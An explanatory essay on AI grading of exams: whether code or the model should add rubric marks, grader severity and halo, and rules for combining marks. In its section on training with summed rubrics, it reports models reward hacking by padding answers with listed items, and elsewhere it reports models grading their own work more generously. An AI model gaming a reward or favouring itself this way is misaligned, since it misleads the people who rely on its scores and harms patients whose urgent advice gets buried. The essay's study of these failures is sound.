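The gain depends on how often the model adds incorrectly. In one test, GPT-4 got 7 of 32 totals wrong by a point. At that rate, adding with code can remove nearly a third of the squared error in the totals. For a model that gets one total in a hundred wrong, it can remove about 2%. The rest of the error comes from the item marks, which exact addition doesn't change.

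### What exact addition guarantees

If the code reads the marks correctly, the total contains no summing error. The same marks always give the same total, and a teacher can check the total or change a weight without running the model again.

*What a difference two years make* compares three AI marking systems on one physics exam. The 2025 system had saved a percentage for each criterion. One criterion combined two steps that the original exam had valued at 1 point and 0.5 points, so the 2026 analysis gave it a weight of 1.5 and recalculated the scores. Saved marks can be added up under a new rule like this even if the model has been retired and the system can't be run again.

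Adding the marks in code does not make the individual marks correct. If the model awards 2 points for a derivation the student never wrote, the code will add those 2 points every time.

### The size of the gain

Take a rubric with ten one-point items. Suppose the model gets each item wrong with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, and is as likely to award a point wrongly as to withhold one. The error on an item is then −1, 0 or +1, with a mean square of 0.05. Because the errors are independent and average zero, their mean squares add up:

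mean squared marking error = 10 × 0.05 = 0.50

Now let the model write the total as well. Call the marking error M and the summing error S, and let E stand for the average over many scripts. The total is off by M + S, so its mean squared error is:

E[(M + S)²] = E[M²] + E[S²] + 2E[MS]

The last term is zero if the slips have nothing to do with the marking errors and the marking errors average zero. A slip of one point has a squared size of 1, so slips in 22% of totals add 0.22 and slips in 1% add 0.01. If every slip makes the total one point too low, the results are:

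| How often the model slips | Mean squared error, model adds | Mean squared error, code adds | Totals equal to the expert's, model adds | Totals equal to the expert's, code adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% of totals | 0.72 | 0.50 | 53% | 64% |
| 1% of totals | 0.51 | 0.50 | 63% | 64% |

In a class of 1,000, code would correct about 104 more students' totals than it spoiled if the rate were 22%, and about 5 more if it were 1%. The 22% is GPT-4's rate in the test with 32 answers, and the 1% is an assumption about a better model.

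### When marking errors go together

Real marking errors are rarely independent and balanced. The simplest example is an answer that deserves all ten points, where every error takes a point away. If the model still misjudges only 5% of the items, the total is half a point too low on average, and the mean squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.725.

Several errors can also have one cause. If the model misreads a line of working on which four criteria depend, all four marks may be wrong. When the errors on any two of n items have a correlation of ρ, and each item is wrong with probability p, the mean squared error becomes:

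n × p × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0.2 between item errors nearly triples the mean squared error here, from 0.50 to 1.40. At a correlation of 1, the model would get every item wrong in the same direction on 5% of the scripts, and the mean squared error would be 5.

A model can be too harsh or too lenient on every script, too. A constant shift of b points adds b² to the mean squared error, so a single point of harshness adds twice as much as all the scattered item errors together. The next table combines these cases with a model that writes totals one point too low 22% of the time:

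| Marking errors | Mean squared error, code adds | Mean squared error, model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and balanced | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Balanced, with a correlation of 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.62 |
| Independent, and one point too harsh throughout | 1.50 | 2.16 |
| Independent, and one point too lenient throughout | 1.50 | 1.28 |

In the last row, adding the marks in code makes the totals less accurate. The model's addition slips pull some of the inflated totals back towards the expert's, and on average this helps whenever the model is more than half a point too lenient. But they help only a random 22% of the scripts. With exact totals, a teacher who knows about the leniency can subtract one point from every script, which brings the mean squared error down to 0.50.

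### At the pass mark

A one-point error in addition doesn't affect whether most students pass, but it can for those near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 6 out of 10, and an expert would give a student exactly 6. If marking errors are independent and balanced, and the addition is exact, the student has an 18% chance of failing. If the model does the adding and writes 22% of totals one point too low, the chance rises to 32%. If it writes only 1% of totals one point too low, the chance is 19%.

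The same slips slightly reduce the number of students who pass when they shouldn't. A student who deserves 5 points has an 18% chance of passing when code does the adding and 15% when the model does. That small gain doesn't make up for the harm to students who deserve a 6.

### One exam, three systems

ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, has tested AI marking on the same handwritten thermodynamics exam in studies published in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Of the 434 students who sat the exam in January 2024, 252 let the researchers use their scripts. The exam has 18 parts, and all the studies use teaching assistants' marks as the reference.

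In *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, a system converted handwritten answers into text, described the drawings in words, and gave both to GPT-4-32k. When the researchers asked for marks on all 22 rubric items of the first problem at once, the model often left items out or gave more points than an item was worth. A script checked each reply and repeated the request if any marks were missing or out of range. The script had to repeat requests so often that the researchers did not extend the 22-item version to the rest of the exam. Asking for a mark on each of the four or five parts of a problem worked much better, so the researchers used that method for the whole exam.

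A total can be accurate even when the item marks behind it are wrong, as one student's answer to the first problem shows. The assistants gave the answer 11.5 of 15 points. Ten runs of the 22-item version gave totals between 5.5 and 14.5, averaging 11.535. But that average included 2.69 points for five items on which the assistants had given nothing, and it was 2.65 points below the assistants' marks on the other 17. Across all the scripts, the model's item marks were also much more strongly correlated with one another than the assistants' were. The researchers concluded that the model tended to mark holistically, with little ability to tell a correct step from an incorrect one.

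Adding up all the part marks in code did not make the results fit for deciding who passes. The published rates for the whole exam imply that the assistants passed 179 of the 252 students, and that the AI system passed only 89 of those 179. It also passed 5 students whom the assistants had failed. The researchers had even lowered the pass mark for the AI totals from 26 points to 24.

In *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024) used GPT-4o to transcribe the pages and GPT-4-Turbo to mark one part at a time. They looked for badly worded criteria by checking which marks varied between runs or didn't fit the pattern of the rest, then rewrote those criteria twice. Agreement with the teaching assistants got slightly worse. The statistics also didn't reveal two copying errors in the rubric.

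They had more success choosing which marks to trust. A statistical model predicted how each student should do on each item, and the system set aside marks that differed too much from the prediction. It also accepted only items that the AI had marked as correct. R², the share of the variation in the AI totals that a straight line fitted to the human totals accounts for, was 0.91 with half of the judgements accepted and 0.96 with 21% accepted.

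These values are high partly because of the selection. A student with more accepted items can earn more points from both graders, so the two subtotals rise together even if the graders disagree about many items. If the assistants had given credit for exactly half of the accepted one-point items in every exam, R² would be 1, even though half of the AI's marks would be wrong.

The 2026 system gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scans of the whole exam and a 25-page document of questions, solutions and marking rules. The rubric had 95 criteria, each earning either zero or full marks. A program checked that every criterion appeared exactly once and that every mark was a permitted value, then added the marks as exact fractions. These checks prevented missing and out-of-range marks, which had occurred in 2024, from entering a total unnoticed.

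| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking model | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-6 Astra |
| Student work it received | Transcript | Transcript | Scanned pages |
| Marks for the whole exam | 18 parts | 85 criteria | 95 criteria |
| Runs | Average of ten | Average of ten | One |
| What did the adding | Code | Code | Code |
| R², whole exam | 0.46 | 0.43 to 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Slope, whole exam | 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.54 | 1.00 |
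| R², a derivation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| R², a diagram | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| R², a numerical calculation | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| R² after setting doubtful work aside | 0.49 (84% kept) | 0.91 (50% kept) | 0.98 (63% kept) |

The slope is the average number of points by which the AI total rises for each extra point from the assistants. Even with a slope of 1 and a high R², the AI totals can be consistently too high or too low compared with the assistants' totals. The 2026 system's fitted line is 1.7 to 1.9 points above the assistants' totals over the whole scale. A student with 24.5 points from the assistants would get about 26.3 from the AI on average, which is above the original pass mark of 26.

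External computation doesn't explain the rise in R² from 0.46 to 0.94, because code did the adding in all three systems and the switch to exact fractions changes a total by far less than a hundredth of a point. Nearly everything else changed at the same time. A stronger model read the original pages instead of a transcript, and the rubric was longer and clearer and no longer allowed partial credit within a criterion. The scores also came from one run instead of the average of ten. *What a difference two years make* doesn't attribute the improvement to any one of these changes. For the diagram, direct access to the page is a plausible cause, because the earlier models couldn't see a line that the verbal description left out.

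Human records also contain discrepancies. In the assistants' workbook, seven totals from the detailed marking sheets differ from those in the summary. The 2024 study gives the exam's maximum as 65 points, but the values it lists for the 18 parts add up to 69.5, the maximum used in 2026. The lower figure may have been a deliberate choice for the grading scale, but a program that checks the sum would still flag the difference.

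### The missing experiment

A simple experiment could measure the gain directly. Researchers would take one set of outputs in which the model gives both item marks and a total, then compare two totals with an expert's: the model's own and one that code computes from the item marks. Both comparisons would use the same item marks, so any difference in agreement would come from the adding. None of the studies cited here ran this test in full.

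The 2024 thermodynamics study comes closest to answering this. On the first problem, R² was 0.58 when code added up 22 item marks and 0.56 when it added up five part marks, but only 0.43 when the model gave a single total. The researchers suggest that addition errors may explain the gap. But each version used a different prompt and separate runs, so the marks behind the totals also differed.

Correct addition can move a model's total away from the assistants' total, so its effect needs measuring. In the study's printed example of a wrong sum, the model gave 11.5 instead of 11, and the assistants had also given 11.5.

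### Severity and changes of version

Once code does the adding, a model's severity is often the largest error a marking system can still correct. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured severity with methods testing experts use for human examiners. Twelve models marked 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and most of them also marked 1,400 English essays. An ENEM essay gets five marks of up to 200 points each, for a maximum of 1,000. Each model marked every essay at least three times.

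The models' average totals ranged from 30 points above the human reference (Llama 3.3) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Their correlations with the human totals were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school choosing a model by correlation would hardly notice this difference. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and the harshest model was 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% between two trained human examiners. The models' standard deviation, which allows for there being eleven models and only two examiners, was still 8 to 15 times as large as the examiners'.

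With a pass mark of 600 points, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays in the sample, judged by the human marks. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human marks to estimate how far the model's marks differed from them on average, and subtracted that difference from the model's marks on the rest. Wrong fails dropped to 10% of the essays, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so over a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

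Applying the same correction to every script can't fully solve the problem, because severity may depend on the quality of the work. In two of the four sets of English essays, the models were harsher on better essays. In one set they showed no such pattern, and in the other they were harsher on weaker ones.

A new version of a model can also shift the marks. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average ENEM total by 133 points, while replacing Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested produced shifts too large to be chance, the smallest being 19 points. A school comparing this year's class with last year's could therefore mistake the effect of a model update for a change in the students' writing, even if the rubric and the adding code had stayed the same. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed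 four of the five shifts, but the smallest took about 100 essays to detect.

The audit also tested for halo, the tendency of an overall impression to influence separate marks. After allowing for each essay's quality, the correlation between a model's five marks averaged between 0.15 and 0.49, depending on the model. If marking errors were correlated that strongly, the mean squared error of a five-item total would be 1.6 to 3 times as large as with independent errors. This estimate is rough because the audit did not compare each mark with an expert's.

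Trained examiners show the halo effect too. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same essays and criteria, no model showed a stronger effect than the more halo-prone of the two examiners, although a first comparison had suggested that the models were at least as prone to it as people. Asking the models for each mark in a separate call roughly halved the effect, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16.

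### Misread handwriting and generous marks

In mathematics, many wrong marks come from misreading the page. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 600 photographed answers from two university courses. Gemini 3 Flash did best, matching the instructors on 95% of item marks. Misreading caused 87% of its errors, and misapplying the rubric caused the rest. Blurred and rotated photos were the main problem. On one rotated page, the model reported a correct final answer that the student had not written and gave credit for it.

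This is the same 5% error rate as in the calculation above, but Gemini 3 Flash wrongly selected a rubric item 2.5 times as often as it wrongly left one out. If each item were worth a point, this imbalance alone would raise the mean squared error of a ten-item total only from 0.50 to about 0.54. A blurred photo that causes errors in several marks at once could raise it much more.

Models can be too generous even with a clean transcript. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 answers by high-school students to 14 mathematics problems. They had first used an AI model to check the transcripts against the scanned pages, and dropped answers whose transcription errors might affect the marking. The models' mean squared error against expert marks ranged from 2.67 for Qwen 3.5 Plus to 7.57 for DeepSeek-V3.2. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the error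 was 0.18, so the rubric was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off. In 26 of them, the disagreement was about how serious an error was, and the model often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, the model was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual notation. They describe the model as favouring work that is "roughly correct", while human examiners apply the rubric more strictly.

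The models in this study wrote their own totals, so some of the error may come from addition. But the same models marked answers written by other language models more accurately than answers written by real students, which summing errors can't easily explain. Gemini 3 Pro's mean squared error was 2.96 on the students' answers and 1.24 on the model-written ones. A marking system tested only on answers written by language models may therefore look more accurate than it will be with real students.

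Adding the marks in code does not correct for a model marking its own work more generously. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven recent models write data-science projects and mark one another's on a 26-item rubric. Models gave their own final projects about 9 percentage points more than the other models did.

### Why averaging repeated runs doesn't correct a biased mark

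Marking each script several times and averaging the results is a common remedy for unstable marks. It works only for the part of the error that changes from run to run. Let b be the model's constant severity, d its lasting disagreement with the expert about a particular script, and σ² the variance between runs. If these parts are independent, the mean squared error after k runs is:

b² + E[d²] + σ²/k

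Averaging more runs reduces only the variance between runs, which can be a small part of the whole. In Sunkavalli's figures for the ENEM totals, differences between models in overall severity contributed a variance of 4,048 squared points, differences over particular essays and essay topics contributed 3,716, and differences between runs contributed 1,877. Averaging ten runs would cut the last figure to 188 but reduce the sum of all three by only 18%.

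Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points (the square root of its mean squared error) even after averaging three runs. It marked 189 points too severely on average, and this bias accounts for about 60% of the mean squared error. Removing the bias would reduce the typical error to about 153 points. As Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate", so extra runs could not achieve the same reduction.

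Close agreement between runs can be misleading. In the 2024 thermodynamics study, some students got very low marks in all ten runs because the transcription had lost their work. When the researchers kept only the exams whose marks varied little and whose totals were above one point, R² for the whole exam rose only from 0.46 to 0.49.

Averaging many runs also can't fully correct the model's addition errors when its totals are more often too low than too high. If the total is one point too low in a random 22% of runs and correct in the rest, the average over many runs will be about 0.22 points below the correct sum. Adding the marks in code removes this error even in a single run.

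## When is a fixed sum worse than the model's overall judgement?

A fixed sum is worse when the value of one criterion depends on another, for example when a single mistake makes the rest of an answer useless. The score will then be bad even if code adds the marks correctly. Two studies, one on training models and one on marking, found that a model's overall rating mostly worked better than adding up separate marks.

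### An overall rating as a training reward

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote a rubric for each question and labelled every criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall. GPT-4o-mini then graded the answers in one of two ways.

In the first method, the grader gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and code computed the weighted sum and divided it by the total weight. The researchers set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the second method, the grader saw the same rubric with its labels, considered all the criteria "holistically" and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

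Both versions improved the model, but the overall rating gave the best results on HealthBench, which scores medical conversations, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench should have suited a fixed sum, because it awards points for separate criteria. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle".

Training on overall ratings still worked better when the grader had a rubric. In a smaller experiment, the HealthBench score was 35.9% with a rubric and 23.9% when the grader had only the question and the answer.

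The two versions differ in more than how the marks are added. A yes-or-no verdict gives the same credit to an answer that half explains a point as to one that ignores it, while an overall rating can reflect the difference. The hand-set weights may also have been poor.

### One score or many marks

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares marking methods that involve no model training. Five models graded four sets of work that experts had already marked. In the simplest method, the model read the whole rubric and gave one score.

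The researchers also tried two ways of splitting the task. Where the rubric could be treated as a list of things to look for, the model judged each item in a separate call, and the system added up the verdicts. Where the rubric described levels of quality, another model broke it down into criteria and subcriteria. An optimiser then chose the weights that gave the smallest error on 85 synthetic examples. The table averages the errors of the five models, as a percentage of each scale:

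| Work marked | How the system combined separate marks | Error with one score | Error with separate marks | Models that did better with separate marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Fitted weights | 12.9% | 15.6% | 0 of 5 |
| Replies to harmful requests | Fitted weights | 11.9% | 25.7% | 0 of 5 |
| Logs of an AI agent ordering DNA | Plain sum | 5.8% | 9.2% | 0 of 5 |
| Answers to biology questions | Plain sum | 16.8% | 14.6% | 3 of 5 |

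The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single-score method with weaker grading models. The method's advantage over separate marks was usually smaller.

How the experts marked the work may explain part of the pattern. They gave each school essay one holistic score from 1 to 6, so a model that gives one holistic score is doing the same task. For the biology answers, they used lists of 1 to 22 items worth one point each, so the reference score was itself a sum. This was the only set on which separate marks did better on average, and most of the gain came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. The other four models averaged about 14% with either method.

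The fitted weights were another weakness. With the researchers' essay criteria, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 9.0% on the synthetic essays and 14.2% on the real ones. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted the synthetic essays too closely, although real essays may also be harder to mark.

### Neither study settles who should add

The results of both studies help answer whether to split a judgement into parts and add them up. They don't show whether the model or code should do the adding, because neither study asked a model to combine a list of marks by a given rule. When a grader rates an answer 7 out of 10 overall, there is no sum that the 7 should equal.

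The biology questions come closest to testing that, because each item was worth one point and the single-score grader had to produce the total itself. But the other method also used a separate call for every item, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the addition.

A school that wants an overall judgement should ask the model for one and record it as a judgement, not as a sum.

### A fatal error that still earns 85%

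*Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) describes a medical assistant that correctly lists the symptoms of a heart attack but recommends seeing a therapist when the patient needs to go to hospital at once. If six of the seven statements in this answer pass, the average is about 0.85, above the usual thresholds of 0.7 to 0.8. Meshkov suggests that an expert would give it 0.3 to 0.5.

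Weights don't necessarily solve this. In an invented 20-point rubric for advice to someone with crushing chest pain, telling the person to call an ambulance is worth 3 points, more than any other item. Seven other items are worth 2 points each and three are worth 1. An answer that covers everything except the ambulance earns 17 points, or 85%.

This is called compensation, because points for easy criteria make up for a missed essential one. Weighting alone would bring the answer below 50% only if the call were worth more than the other ten items together, but then an answer that said only "call an ambulance" would score more than half.

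A short piece of code can apply a different rule to the same verdicts:

```
score   = 100 * points / 20
gated   = 0 if call_missing else score
capped  = min(score, 40) if call_missing else score
minimum = 100 * min(verdicts)    # each verdict is 0 or 1
```

The rules give very different results for three answers:

| Rule | Omits only the call | Includes the call, omits one 1-point item | Includes the call, omits four 2-point items |
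|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 85% | 95% | 60% |
| Gate | 0% | 95% | 60% |
| Cap at 40% | 40% | 95% | 60% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gate and the cap both rank the dangerous answer last. Taking the minimum is too harsh for a list of yes-or-no items, since a single missed item brings the score to zero. It works better with a few graded qualities. An essay that scores 90% for accuracy, 80% for completeness and 70% for clarity would get 70% overall.

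A gate also makes one verdict far more important. If the model overlooks the mention of an ambulance in a perfect answer, the sum falls by 15 percentage points, but the gated score falls to zero. A person should therefore check every zero that a gate produces.

Power means cover the range between an average and a minimum:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ xᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

When p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and lowering p gives low marks more weight. For marks of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7, Meshkov gets 0.867 at p = 1 and 0.773 at p = −10, which is closer to the minimum of 0.7.

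The change is much more abrupt when one mark is zero. Meshkov's method has a strictness setting from 0.1 (strictest) to 1.0, which determines p and an extra penalty for failed items. For six full marks and one zero, his formulas give 0.73 at a setting of 0.5 but less than 0.001 at 0.45. A school that wanted to give such an answer 0.4 would do better to set a cap.

Stricter averages also didn't match human ratings better in Meshkov's tests. On news summaries rated for faithfulness, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.642 at the strictest setting tested and 0.667 at the most lenient. An existing tool that averages yes-or-no verdicts reached 0.676. The tests used summaries and casual conversations, so they don't show whether strict rules help in medicine, where a single error can matter most.

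### Weights, overlaps and criteria that everyone meets

A rubric in a paper by Gunjal and colleagues shows how arbitrary weights can be. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 units for full correction, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, which is failing to mention the risk of overcorrection.

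The rubric comes with numbers from 5 for essential criteria to −1 for the pitfall, but the training used the four hand-set weights instead. The choice can change which of two answers scores higher:

| The answer's only fault | Score with the rubric's numbers | Score with the hand-set weights |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the optional point | 20/22 = 91% | 5.0/5.3 = 94% |
| Doesn't mention the risk | 21/22 = 95% | 4.4/5.3 = 83% |

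The same rubric can count one mistake three times. An answer that recommends all 780 units without mentioning partial correction or the reasons for it fails an essential criterion, an important one and the pitfall. With the hand-set weights, it loses 2.6 of 5.3 points and scores 51%. The overlap usefully penalises a dangerous answer, but nobody chose the size of the penalty.

Criteria also differ in how much they separate one answer from another. If every student gets full marks for presentation, that criterion can't affect the ranking, whatever its weight. If marks for organisation are always 8 or 9 out of 10 while marks for evidence range from 0 to 5, evidence will mostly decide the order, even though it is worth half as much.

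Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied a similar problem in systems that use the grader's confidence as the item mark. A criterion that the grader finds easy to judge gets more extreme marks, so it has more influence on the total than its weight suggests. When they rescaled the marks to correct for this, making the average gap between met and unmet the same for every criterion, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset.

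This is partly because stretching a small gap between two answers also magnifies the noise in it. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers worked better, both for ranking and as a reward when training models to write.

### When a model trains on the sum

Compensation does more damage in training, because training pushes the model towards whichever points are easiest to earn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the medical criteria fixed and changed how they were combined into a reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each reward and used another language model to judge its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians, about whether the model makes the right decision for the patient.

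| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

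Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. This was predictable from how the reward changed when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

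Grouping works by making criteria depend on one another, so that a group passes only if all its criteria are met. The group's verdict is the product of the qᵢ, where qᵢ is 1 if criterion i is met and 0 if it is not. The best version also adds a failure condition to each group, such as delaying urgent care. In these experiments the grader judged each group as a whole, but code could apply the rule exactly by multiplying separate verdicts for each criterion.

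None of the trained models regained the untrained model's level of appropriateness. Points still add up across groups, so long answers are still rewarded. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points in writing tasks but fell in science, where using an overall score or simple grouping instead recovered at most 3.2 points.

A larger medical model showed a similar effect. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares training on a weighted sum with training on overall ratings, after 200 steps of each. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, the model trained on the sum scored 56.2 and the other scored 50.5. After an adjustment that penalises long answers, the scores were 3.8 and 31.9. The model trained on the sum wrote answers about twice as long and met 89.6% of the positive criteria, against 72.9% with overall ratings. A grader's overall rating may stop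 rising once extra details no longer improve its judgement of the answer, while a sum rises with every one. The developers chose the overall rating.

The mix of criteria in the rubrics adds to this incentive. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria check for the presence of something and only 22.5% for its absence, so a longer answer has many more ways to gain points than to lose them.

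Other rules have brought smaller gains. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tests a reward based on the statistics behind many standardised exams. Three models scored 0.1 to 0.7 points higher with this reward than with the standard one, and their answers were shorter in all 12 comparisons.

These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary exams, because a student doesn't get thousands of attempts to learn what the grader rewards. But students who know that they earn a mark for every listed point, and lose none for padding, have the same incentive to write down everything they can think of.

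### Can a better rule replace the overall rating?

Supporters of external computation reply that if a sum gives bad scores, someone should write a better rule and let code apply it. This works for the chest-pain answer, because anyone can write a rule that caps the score if the answer doesn't say to call an ambulance.

A fixed sum can be worse than the model's overall judgement when an expert can recognise a good combination of qualities but can't write down a rule for it. One essay may jump between topics and still persuade, because each jump sharpens a contrast. Another may jump just as much and obscure its argument. Both could get the same marks for structure and evidence, and an examiner could still rightly prefer the first. Any formula applied to those marks would give both essays the same score, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

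Even when the marks contain enough information, finding the rule can be impractical. Twenty yes-or-no criteria form 190 pairs, any of which might interact, and more than a million possible combinations of marks. Learning the interactions from examples would take many expert-marked scripts, and when RAND fitted much simpler weights to 85 synthetic essays, they did poorly on real ones. In such cases, the model's overall rating may be better than any available formula.

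It is unclear how often this happens. In the medical training experiment, written groups with failure conditions did as well as the overall score (36.8 and 36.7), so the overall score added nothing measurable to the written rules. On RAND's essays, splitting the rubric into weighted parts never did better than giving a single score. Essay quality may be harder to put into rules than medical urgency, or the weights may have been bad.

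### Keeping both scores

A marking system can also use both methods. The model gives the item marks, and code computes the total, applying any gates or caps. In a separate call, the model rates the whole answer without seeing those marks, since marks given together tend to influence one another. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, a person reviews the answer.

The scores first need a common scale, because a rating of 7 out of 10 may not correspond to 70% of the points. A few hundred scripts marked by experts can show the average total for each rating. If answers rated 3 usually earn about 35%, the chest-pain answer, with a rating of 3 and a sum of 85%, has a gap of 50 percentage points, and an examiner would see it even if nobody had thought to add a gate.

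The threshold determines how much work the check creates. Suppose the sum is badly wrong for 30 of 1,000 scripts. If the check catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, an examiner has to read about 73 scripts, of which 24 need a new score. The check misses the other six bad scores. These rates are invented, and a school would have to measure its own.

None of the studies cited here tested this complete design, so its support is indirect. In the medical training experiment, two language models compared answers without seeing a rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answers to the sum-trained model's in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%, although the sum-trained model had the higher coverage score. An overall judgement can therefore reveal a problem that the sum does not show. In Kortemeyer and Nöhl's physics study, agreement with human graders was also much closer after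 doubtful marks were set aside, though part of that improvement came from the selection itself.

The check can't catch errors that affect both scores equally. If the model misreads a page, it may give the same wrong credit in the item marks and in the overall rating, so an examiner should also read a random sample of scripts where the two scores are close. The examiner should note the reason for every changed score. If the same reason keeps coming up, the school can add it to the rubric as a gate or a cap, and code can apply it to every later script.
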